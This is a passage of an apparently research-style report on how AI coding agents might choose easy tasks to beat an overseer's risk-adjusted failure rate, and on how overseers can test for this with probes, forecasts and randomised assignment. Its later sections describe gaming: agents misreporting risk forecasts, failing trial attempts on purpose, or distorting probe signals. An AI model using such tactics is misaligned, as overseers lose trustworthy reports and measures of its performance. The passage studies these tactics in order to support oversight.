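The original test used all the text before the line where the model gives its final answer. On 510 logic questions, 56% of the responses already contained the correct conclusion by that point, so a probe could recognise a correct answer instead of predicting one. This inflates the activations' lead over length and token confidence, which don't capture what the stated conclusion is.

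In the GSM8K version, Kirin also cut the text where the correct number first appeared, to keep that number from the probe, but this made the length of the text depend on whether the answer was right. Many answers were also mislabeled as failures because the model ran out of tokens, so a probe that detected long solutions would have seemed to detect failures. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct.

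A probe's measured accuracy can be inflated when related items appear in both its training and test data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a companion study, provides the clearest example. It trained a probe to pick which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. An early version created two rows of data from each pair of replies, one the exact negative of the other, and then split the rows at random. Many test rows were negatives of training rows, and the probe's accuracy was 84.5%. It fell to about 61% after Kirin kept both rows from each pair on the same side of the split and fixed a separate problem with the way long conversations were shortened.

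In a test of task failure, the related items are repeated attempts at the same task. Activations can identify a task much more precisely than a few recorded features can. If attempts at a task are split between the training and test data, the probe can learn how that task usually turns out and score well on the test attempts. The baseline can't do this, so the probe's advantage looks larger than it is. Keeping all attempts at a task in the same split prevents this.

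Kirin had combined the activations and baseline features into one list and compressed it before fitting the probe. The compression keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the handful of baseline features added little variation next to 24,576 activations. In one dataset, the baseline features kept 0.011% of the weight. The "combined" predictor was therefore almost the same as the activations alone, and the reported increase was only the difference between the activations' score and the baseline's score.

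This error can hide a gap instead of inflating it. On the 1,164 questions, it would have given an increase of 0.683 − 0.681 = 0.002 instead of 0.053. Kirin's corrected method compresses only the activations, then adds the baseline features.

### Early signals in other studies

A probe's high AUROC from the first few tokens can come entirely from question difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe predicted a model's success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, but includes no baseline for difficulty. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt the probe for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, using data with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The rebuilt probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

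The within-problem comparison requires more than one attempt per problem. Bulut's later checks found a little information about individual attempts, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of these, the failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, which resembles the rushed answers in Kirin's data.

Bulut also ran a test similar to Kirin's, with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline used the human difficulty level, the topic and simple facts about the text. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, some of them based on activations, changed the AUROC by 0.026. The interval ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the data could not rule out a moderate effect.

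Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two open-weight models working as coding agents, after one to ten turns of work. When comparing runs at the same task, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. The software project the agent was working on could be identified almost perfectly from the same activations. In a separate comparison of 17 agents, failures were easier to predict during a run for weaker models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Kirin's result for a small model may therefore not carry over to stronger ones.

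*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probes predicted failure from an agent's first round of interaction, early enough to save computation by stopping runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early predictions may reflect the task's difficulty instead of anything specific to the run. The predictions could save computation even if that is true. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), measures of an agent's uncertainty did not clearly separate failed runs from successful ones until near the end of the run.

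### Dropping a task midway

Kirin also tested activations from the end of the question, which an agent would already have when deciding whether to accept a task. Adding them to the question features raised AUROC by 0.026 on the 1,164 logic questions (interval −0.010 to 0.058) and by 0.012 on the 2,000 GSM8K problems (−0.093 to 0.122). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that the model had private information when it would have had to decide.

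Signals from the first 48 tokens come too late to guide the choice of task, unless the agent can drop a task midway.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how much dropping tasks can change a failure rate. To save money, they trained small language models as monitors that read a coding agent's three most recent actions and their results, and stopped runs that seemed likely to fail. They tested the monitors by replaying completed runs, so they knew how each stopped run would have ended. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had attempted 213 tasks and failed 69. The monitor stopped 35 of the failures, but also 37 of the 144 successes.

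| How the overseer counts dropped tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes every task | 32% |
| Dropped tasks are ignored | 24% |
| Dropped tasks count as failures | 50% |

If the risk model predicted 32% for every task, ignoring the dropped tasks would give the agent a selection advantage of eight percentage points. The signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.62 between points in different runs where the agent had spent similar amounts, but it had a large effect because the monitor dropped a third of the runs. On another set of 425 tasks, the main version of the monitor stopped only nine runs, and the failure rate among the rest fell by less than one percentage point.

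Some of the eight points may come from dropping hard tasks, and some from dropping attempts that had started badly by chance. A ceiling based on pass rates accounts only for the first part. Neither part reflects skill, and both would disappear if the agent had to finish every attempt.

Dropping an attempt and retrying the same task is different, because it can raise the chance of completing that task. Kirin tested a version of this on 180 hard logic questions. The model started six answers to each question, and a probe kept the best two after 80 tokens, then chose between them once they were finished. This gave a correct answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% when the model finished three answers and the probe chose among them. The interval for the difference, −2.2 to 12.2 points, includes zero. An agent that improves its results this way has not selected easier tasks, so an overseer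 should count the whole series as one attempt.

Counting dropped tasks as failures removes the reward for abandoning them, but it also gives the agent an incentive to keep spending money on runs it predicts will fail.

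## Agents' forecasts before a task and their choice of tasks

An agent gains from a difficulty signal only if it bases its choices on that signal. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied both forecasts and choices. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, while the other two families showed no such trend.

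### Accepting and declining contracts

In a second experiment, each model received nine coding contracts, one at a time. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its chance of success and whether it would accept the contract in the same response. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result before seeing the next contract. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences per model and chose contracts so that the model could solve half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that accepted only the contracts it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer.

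GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so the profit increase came from starting to decline some contracts rather than from getting better at telling them apart.

Profit here can be converted into selection advantage. Suppose a risk model gives every contract a 50% chance of failure. If a model accepts half of the contracts and earns 10 cents per offer, it fails on 40% of those it accepts, which is an advantage of 10 percentage points.

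However, the experiment could not show that the models had private information. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models they first tested had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so an overseer with one peer model's results could have predicted every outcome.

### Overconfidence and ranking

An agent can be badly overconfident and still pick the easiest tasks. Suppose the risk model predicts a 50% chance of failure for each of four tasks, and two agents with the same abilities must each accept two of them.

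| Task | Actual chance of failure | First agent's forecast | Second agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 4% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 6% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 8% | 50% |

The first agent forecasts an average failure rate of 5%, when the true average is 50%. Its Brier score is 0.44, much worse than the second agent's 0.25. But it accepts tasks A and B, where it fails 30% of the time, which gives it a selection advantage of 20 points. The second agent's forecasts are right on average, but it can only pick tasks at random, so it has no selection advantage.

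Overconfidence matters if an agent accepts every task it expects to complete. The first agent would then take all four tasks and have no advantage. Its overconfidence protects the overseer only until the agent or its developer compares the forecasts with past results. Multiplying the first agent's forecasts by ten would correct them completely without changing their order.

Kaddour and colleagues made such a correction by rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for finished patches, which reduced their average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. The rescaled forecasts would still have an AUROC of 0.58.

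Forecasts made before the work began ranked tasks slightly better. These are the results for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files:

| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 |

The 95% intervals for the first two AUROCs run from about 0.50 to above 0.75, so the ranking may be little better than chance. Recalibration can recover few differences between tasks when nearly every forecast is close to 100%, as Gemini's are.

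Models can also be underconfident. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software faults. GPT-5.2 gave itself a 63% chance on average and solved 81%. Its Brier score was 20% worse than if it had always forecast its own average success rate. Adding 17 points to each forecast, to correct its average error, would remove nearly all of that shortfall. For GPT-5-mini, a constant correction would remove only about a third of the shortfall.

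Only the two Claude models beat that simple baseline. Claude Opus 4.5 beat it by about 0.009, which would allow a selection advantage of up to 10 points if the overseer made no adjustments and the agent accepted half of the tasks. This estimate is rough because Opus failed only 18 tasks. Adjusting for features such as task length might reduce the advantage.

An agent's forecasts can affect which tasks it gets even when the agent doesn't choose them itself. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which a formula turned each model's forecasts of success and cost into a bid. *Agora* (2026) also computes bids from confidence and cost, after correcting the confidence. Overconfidence can affect which agent gets the work in these systems. Gemini 3 Pro, with an average forecast of 93%, won 85% of its simulated auctions, while GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both solved 81% of the tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan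 also note that bidding adds little if an agent's forecast contains only information the buyer already has. The same condition limits selection after risk adjustment.

### Whether choices follow forecasts

Barkan and colleagues found that models nearly always accepted a contract when their forecast was above a cutoff and declined it when their forecast was below. The researchers fitted a separate cutoff for each level of past earnings. The models were averse to risk, which helps explain why a small fall in confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts.

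This evidence is weaker than it seems because the models wrote the forecast and then the decision in one line, and the instructions told them to decline contracts they were not confident about. They may simply have kept the two answers consistent. A low cutoff would also fit any model that accepted almost every contract, whatever its reasons.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by collecting ratings and choices in separate sessions. Five older models, including GPT-4o, rated how motivated they were to do each task from 0 to 100. In other sessions, they chose one of two tasks and did it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. Models also strongly avoided a task when told it was probably too difficult for them, but they were also told that effort would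 make no real difference, so difficulty alone may not explain the avoidance. The motivation ratings also reflected the task's interest and value, so they are not forecasts of success.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model's choices predict its success beyond what recorded features predict, though it used single questions. The model could answer each question or pass it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. Ackerman compared these decisions with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, controlling for features such as topic and length, and for human difficulty ratings where they existed.

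Many models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the partial correlation between keeping a question and being able to answer it never exceeded 0.3. For a model that answers half of the questions, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a selection advantage of at most 15 points. Visible cues of difficulty often influenced the decision as much as the model's own ability did, and models sometimes misread those cues. Several models declined questions that asked for a number more often than other questions, even though they had done better than average on them.

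A model's choice of task can also follow preferences unrelated to success. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then started on the one they chose, with no score at stake. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models generally chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also preferred professional and technical work to real estate work.

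Such preferences could lower an agent's adjusted failure rate if the tasks it dislikes happen to be harder than the risk model predicts. If those tasks happen to be easier, the preferences could make it harder to detect that the agent is also choosing tasks based on its forecasts, much as the presence of cautious buyers may make private information harder to detect in insurance.

Some choices of easy tasks would add no predictive information once an overseer's risk model adjusted for observable features of the tasks. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose to make simpler potions than people did, with two ingredients instead of four. An overseer could record the number of ingredients and include it in the risk model.

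### Declining impossible or unsafe tasks

AgentAbstain is a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when they should decline a task. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, where agents use tools to send email or transfer money, for example. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or ask about.

In one task, the agent must check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the variant the agent should decline, the official register lists a 2025 version instead. Other reasons to decline include missing details, conflicting instructions, a lack of suitable tools, and a serious risk that appears only after work has started.

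An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in *AGENTABSTAIN*. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%.

Models acted on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but declined only 59% of those they should have declined. The two abilities were almost unrelated. If they were independent, models would have got both tasks right in about 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual average. Models did best when they lacked the necessary tools (67% of pairs) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%).

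These results provide little evidence about whether agents can pick easy tasks for credit. In AgentAbstain, the reason to decline is in the task or its environment and applies to every agent, however capable. An agent that picks tasks for credit declines tasks it could reasonably attempt, because it expects to do worse on them than the risk model predicts.

An agent could therefore fail every pair in AgentAbstain by always acting when given a single task, yet still choose the easiest tasks from a list. Another could pass every pair but have no selection advantage because it accepts all the legitimate work it is offered. The benchmark does test the related skill of recognising before starting that the available tools are not enough.

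### Comparing assigned and chosen tasks

None of these experiments rewarded an agent for its risk-adjusted results. Barkan and colleagues rewarded profit, Ackerman rewarded the number of correct answers, and AgentAbstain scores whether the agent acts or declines correctly. We therefore lack evidence on how selectively agents choose tasks under a risk-adjusted score.

Agents with the same forecasts can choose different tasks if they are rewarded differently. Under Barkan and colleagues' payment rule, an agent choosing among the 400 bug fixes would favour the 200 short ones, which give it no selection advantage. If it were instead rewarded for beating the risk model, it would favour the 200 without a warning, which give it a selection advantage of ten points. An experiment that rewards profit could therefore miss selection that a risk-adjusted score would produce.

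To measure that selection, a company could run the same agent under two conditions. It would divide its tasks at random into two groups. The agent must attempt every task in one group but may decline tasks in the other. The company then calculates

selection advantage = (actual − predicted failure rate on assigned tasks) − (actual − predicted failure rate on chosen tasks)

This comparison separates the two explanations for the coding agent's 35% failure rate:

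| Agent | Assigned tasks: predicted, actual | Chosen tasks: predicted, actual | Selection advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that selects | 45%, 45% | 45%, 35% | 10 points |
| More capable agent that does not select | 45%, 35% | 45%, 35% | 0 points |

With 200 attempts in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so the company would detect a ten-point advantage only about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point advantage, it would need about 1,100 attempts in each group. If the agent declined half the tasks it was offered, the company would have to offer about 2,200 tasks to get enough attempts in the second group.

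An agent might also work harder on tasks it has chosen, which would look like selection. To separate the two, the company could ask the agent which tasks it wants before drawing the groups. In the assigned group, the agent then attempts both the tasks it wanted and the ones it would have declined, in fresh sessions that do not mention its earlier choice. If it beats the risk model by more on the tasks it wanted, the difference comes from which tasks it chose rather than from extra effort after being given a choice.

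The company should leave out tasks that any agent ought to decline, and tell the agent how it calculates the score. Repeating the experiment with a reward based on the plain failure rate would show whether risk adjustment changes the agent's choices. Forecasts collected in separate sessions would show whether those choices follow the agent's expectations among tasks that the risk model rates the same. An agent that does not choose tasks this way when told about the score might still learn to if its developer trained it on that score, so the company would need to repeat the test after such training.

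## Running the test on an overseer's risk model

Suppose a company's deployed risk model uses only task length, and predicts that 25% of short tasks and 55% of long ones will fail. The company wants to know how much a difficulty signal could help its coding agent select tasks. It can find out in nine steps. All the numbers for this company are invented.

1. Fix the adjustment features and the deployed risk model in writing. Note the share of tasks the agent usually accepts (here 80%) and the smallest number of failures that would make the test worth running.
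2. Collect outcomes on tasks the agent did not choose. The company assigns 4,000 tasks, half of them short, and the agent attempts each one twice in separate sessions.
3. Record the signals before there are any outcomes. The company saves the model's activations at the end of each task description.
4. Split the data by task, keeping both attempts at a task together. The company trains a probe on 1,000 tasks, uses another 1,000 for steps 5 and 6, and holds out the remaining 2,000.
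5. Refit the risk model on X. The new predictions are 20% for short tasks and 60% for long ones.
6. Fit a second model on X and S. The company divides tasks of each length into equal groups with low and high probe scores.
7. Compare Brier scores on the held-out tasks.
8. Calculate an interval for the difference by resampling tasks.
9. Convert the gap into a limit at the agent's acceptance rate.

The table shows each model's predictions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the held-out tasks fail at exactly the rates in the last column.

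| Held-out tasks | Deployed model | Refitted on length | Length and probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low score | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Short, high score | 25% | 20% | 27% |
| Long, low score | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| Long, high score | 55% | 60% | 67% |
| Brier score | 0.2025 | 0.2000 | 0.1951 |

The prediction gap is 0.2025 − 0.1951 = 0.0074. Refitting on length removes 0.0025 of it, and the other 0.0049 comes from the probe score.

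An overseer who chose the features after seeing the results could make the gap look larger or smaller. Garg recommends stating the baseline before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of baselines if no single choice is obvious. The company might use length alone, then add the number of files, then a peer model's forecast. Kirin also set a minimum of 30 wrong held-out answers in advance. When the first test on GSM8K had only 21, Kirin ran a larger one.

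### The interval and the limit

To calculate the interval, the company draws 2,000 tasks at random from the held-out set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in Brier scores. It does this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each draw includes both attempts at a task, because they tend to have the same outcome. If the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 within each group of the table, the interval runs from 0.0047 to 0.0101. Drawing single attempts would give 0.0052 to 0.0096, which is too narrow.

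Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. It divides the tasks into parts, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others. But the results from different folds are not independent, because their training data overlap, a problem that a single held-out set avoids. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies that compared predictors using cross-validation and found that 97% had ignored this dependence. In simulations with two equally good predictors, the most common tests gave false positives about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised that to 77%.

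The deployed model is right on average, so sd(D) is the square root of the gap, or 8.6 percentage points. For an agent that accepts 80% of its tasks, the limit on selection advantage is half of that, 4.3 points (3.4 to 5.0). After the refit, the limit would be 3.5 points (2.5 to 4.2).

If the agent later beat the deployed model by 6 points on tasks it had chosen, selection through length and the probe score could not explain the whole lead, but selection through a better signal might. Based on the two attempts at each task, the ceiling for any signal available beforehand is 0.105, which would allow selection to produce a lead of up to 16 points.

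With 200 held-out tasks instead of 2,000, the interval for the gap would run from −0.001 to 0.016. The company could not tell whether there was a gap, or rule out a selection advantage of 6 points.

### Outcomes for accepted tasks only

The agent's ordinary work is a poor substitute for the assigned tasks, because the more completely an agent selects on a signal, the less an overseer can learn about that signal from the accepted tasks. Suppose the agent has been declining every task with a high probe score. It fails 13% of the remaining short tasks and 53% of the remaining long ones. When the company refits its model to those results, the probe score adds nothing because it is low for every task in the data, so the measured gap is zero. Meanwhile, the agent fails 33% of an equal mix of short and long tasks, where the deployed model predicts 40%, and the seven-point difference looks like skill.

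A declined task usually leaves no record of how the model would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. By contrast, the hospital data from Alur and colleagues included discharged patients who came back. If another agent or an engineer does the declined task, the outcome only shows how hard it was for them.

The company can correct for this by assigning a random sample of the declined tasks anyway. If the agent declines 1,000 tasks and the company assigns it 100 of them, each of the 100 counts ten times in the analysis. The estimate is then right on average, though less precise than if the agent had attempted all 1,000.

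A signal can also change the outcome, as a physician's decision to admit a patient could. Suppose the company sends an engineer to help whenever the probe score is high, and this cuts the failure rate on short tasks with high scores from 27% to 13%. Short tasks now fail at the same rate whatever their score, so the signal appears useless for them. To avoid this, nobody who can affect the work should see the signals during the test.

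### Many activations and few failures

With only 1,000 training tasks, a linear classifier with 24,576 inputs, like Kirin's, can usually match every training outcome exactly. Its Brier score on those tasks would be close to zero, so the gap would seem to be about 0.20.

On new tasks, overfitting hides a gap instead. Suppose the activations contain no information beyond length, but the larger model fitted to them moves each prediction up or down by ten points at random. Its Brier score is then 0.2100, which is 0.1² = 0.01 worse than the refitted model's 0.2000. If the activations did carry enough information to produce the company's gap of 0.0049, the same errors would raise the larger model's score from 0.1951 to 0.2051, and it would still look worse than the refitted model.

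Economists have the same difficulty when they compare a simple forecast with one that uses more variables. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2005) corrects for it by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. For the useless activations, that gives 0.2100 − 0.0100 = 0.2000, and the difference between the models disappears, as it should. In 48 sets of simulations where the extra variables were useless, a test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time typically gave them less than 1% of the time without the correction, so it would also miss many real effects. With the correction, it typically gave them about 8% of the time.

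The corrected difference can help detect extra information, but the company should not put it into the formula for the limit, because the correction also subtracts the effect of any real information. For the informative activations with fitting errors, the average squared difference between the forecasts is 0.0049 + 0.0100 = 0.0149. The corrected score is 0.2051 − 0.0149 = 0.1902, which is 0.0098 below the refitted model's score, or twice the true gap. Halving the corrected difference gives the true gap here, but only because the fitting errors are unrelated to the real differences in risk.

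The company mostly avoids these errors by training a probe on separate tasks to reduce the activations to one score. The second model then only has to estimate how failure rates vary with that score. This does not help when there are too few failures. In one of Kirin's early tests, which had about 19 wrong held-out answers, the activations seemed to raise AUROC by 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290, so the true increase could have been negligible or very large.

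### Testing a difference in AUROC

Many researchers compare two AUROCs with the DeLong test, but it can be badly misleading when one model contains all the features of the other, as the company's second model does.

*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* reports simulations with 500 patients, in which the researchers fitted and compared the models on the same data. When the new marker was useless, the DeLong test gave a false alarm at most 0.6% of the time, although a test at the 5% level should do so 5% of the time. In one setting with a useful marker, the DeLong test detected the improvement in 10% of simulations, while a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the outcomes are under the two fitted models, detected it in 60%.

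A coin flip shows part of the reason. Suppose 20 of 100 equally long tasks fail, and the analyst flips a coin for each task and gets 50 heads, 12 of them, by luck, on failed tasks. A regression treats heads as a sign of risk, and the AUROC on the same tasks is 0.56. If only 8 failures had been heads, the regression would have treated tails as the sign of risk, with the same AUROC. The DeLong test assumes that a useless marker lowers AUROC about half the time, but the regression is fitted to the same tasks, so its coefficient takes whichever sign fits them. Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, identify this problem and also point out that the test treats patients' predictions as independent, although they all depend on the same estimated coefficients.

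Held-out data remove both faults but introduce another. A useless marker adds noise to the larger model's predictions, which tends to lower that model's AUROC on new cases, so an analyst should not expect the two models' AUROCs to be equal. In simulations by Seshan and colleagues where the existing marker was informative, the test's false alarm rate on held-out data ranged from 2% to 9%.

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) objects that the early simulations misused the DeLong test. The test compares two fixed models on independent data, and its false alarm rate was close to 5% when the paper simulated that case. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the test can establish whether one finished model ranks new cases better than another, but a signal may still contain information that the finished model failed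 to capture.

Chen and colleagues also found that the likelihood-ratio test can give too many false alarms in small samples. With 90 patients and 16 markers, it gave them 10% of the time. The test also assumes independent outcomes, so the company should enter only one attempt per task. With 1,000 tasks and two or three features, the test is a reasonable check on whether the signal adds information. The company still needs the Brier scores to measure the size of the gap.

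### Imprecise measures of difficulty

A signal can add information simply because the overseer measured an adjustment feature badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, so ice cream sales should not help predict deaths once the analyst accounts for temperature. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 10,000 datasets of 120 days each in which the analyst could adjust only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, and real temperature explained just 40% of the variation in those ratings. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of the datasets.

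More data makes the mistake more likely, because the regression then estimates more precisely a relationship that imprecise ratings created. Testing on held-out data does not help, because the ratings there are just as imprecise.

Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern in real data on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, are thought to be the same in both. Ordinary regressions often suggested that each questionnaire's version of a trait predicted behaviour beyond the other's. With a method that accounts for measurement error, the two versions almost never made separate contributions to the prediction.

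An agent can benefit in the same way. In another invented example, half of the tasks are actually short and fail 20% of the time, and half are actually long and fail 60% of the time. Nothing else affects difficulty. An engineer labels each task short or long and is right 80% of the time. The agent judges each task itself and is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the engineer's.

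| Engineer's label | Agent's judgement | Share of tasks | Risk model's prediction | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| Short | Long | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| Long | Short | 16% | 52% | 40% |
| Long | Long | 34% | 52% | 58% |

The agent's judgement lowers the Brier score by 0.0068, but only because it provides a second estimate of length. With accurate labels the improvement would be zero, so it is not evidence that the agent has special insight into its own failures.

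The limit on selection still holds, because the company adjusts for the engineer's labels and not for the true lengths. If the agent accepts the half of the tasks it judges short, it fails on 28% of them. The risk model predicts 36%, because the engineer labelled some of those tasks long. The selection advantage is 7.7 points, under the limit of 8.2.

The appropriate calculation therefore depends on the purpose. To find out whether the agent's signals contain information beyond task length, the company can follow Westfall and Yarkoni and repeat the analysis under a range of assumptions about how reliable the labels are. To limit selection, it should use the labels exactly as the risk model does. This kind of gap is also easier to fix than most, because the company could ask more engineers to estimate each task's length without needing anything from the agent.

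### Adding the signal to the risk model

Once the company finds that a signal predicts failure, it could add the signal to its risk model. In the main example, the model would then predict failure rates of 13% and 53% for tasks with low probe scores. An agent that accepted only those tasks would fail at exactly the predicted rate, so it would gain nothing by selecting on the probe score. It could still select tasks using anything the probe misses.

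The change also gives the agent a reason to distort the signal. Suppose the signal is the agent's report of "low" or "high" risk, with the same four failure rates as before. The model without the signal is the one refitted on length, and each row has equal numbers of short and long tasks.

| Risk model and agent's behaviour | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
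| Length only; accepts the low-risk half | 40% | 33% | 7 points |
| Length and report; accepts the low-risk half and reports honestly | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| Length and report; accepts everything and reports high risk | 47% | 40% | 7 points |
| Length and report; accepts the low-risk half but reports it as high risk | 47% | 33% | 14 points |

By misreporting, an agent can gain twice as much as it could when the company ignored its reports. The company could counter blanket exaggeration by using only the difference between each report and the agent's average report for tasks of that length. But the agent could still gain 14 points by reporting high risk for the tasks it intends to accept and low risk for the rest.

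Penalising inaccurate forecasts reduces the incentive to overstate risk but does not remove it. Suppose the risk model takes a stated probability at face value and the company subtracts ten times the forecast's squared error from the agent's score. Overstating the risk by an amount d then adds d to the score but increases the penalty by 10d² on average. Because the added penalty depends on the square of d, a small enough exaggeration always raises the score overall. For example, overstating by five points adds 5 points and increases the average penalty by 2.5.

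It is unclear whether current models would exploit this. The forecasts that Barkan and colleagues collected did not affect the models' earnings, so they are poor evidence of how a model would report if its forecasts affected its score. The company could check by continuing to assign some tasks at random and comparing the reports with the results, provided the agent cannot tell which tasks are part of the check.

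The other signals are also open to distortion, but in different ways:

| Signal | Cost | Access needed | How it could be distorted if it affected the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | Marked tasks to train the probe, then one reading of each task description | The model's activations | Training the agent on its adjusted score could change the activations that the probe reads |
| Self-reported confidence | One short answer per task | Ordinary use of the model | The agent can overstate its risk |
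| Sampled pass rate | Several full attempts per task | Ordinary use of the model, and a way to mark the attempts | The agent can fail trial attempts on purpose |

A probe is probably the hardest of the three for an agent to distort during ordinary work, because the agent would have to change its activations in the right direction without seeing the score. This protection is weaker if the agent's developer runs the probe and benefits from a good result.

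Adjusting for any of these signals can also hide differences in skill. If a new version of the agent fails less often, the company can keep that improvement visible by holding the average prediction for each task length at its old level and using the signal only to compare tasks of the same length.

For these reasons, the company would do better to use the signals to audit its risk model and leave them out of the agent's score. If the audit finds a gap, the company can refit the model, measure length more carefully or record whatever feature the signal seems to reflect. It can also let the agent decline fewer tasks. Raising the minimum acceptance rate from 80% to 90% would lower the limit under the deployed model from 4.3 points to 2.9, and the agent could not undo that by misreporting its confidence.
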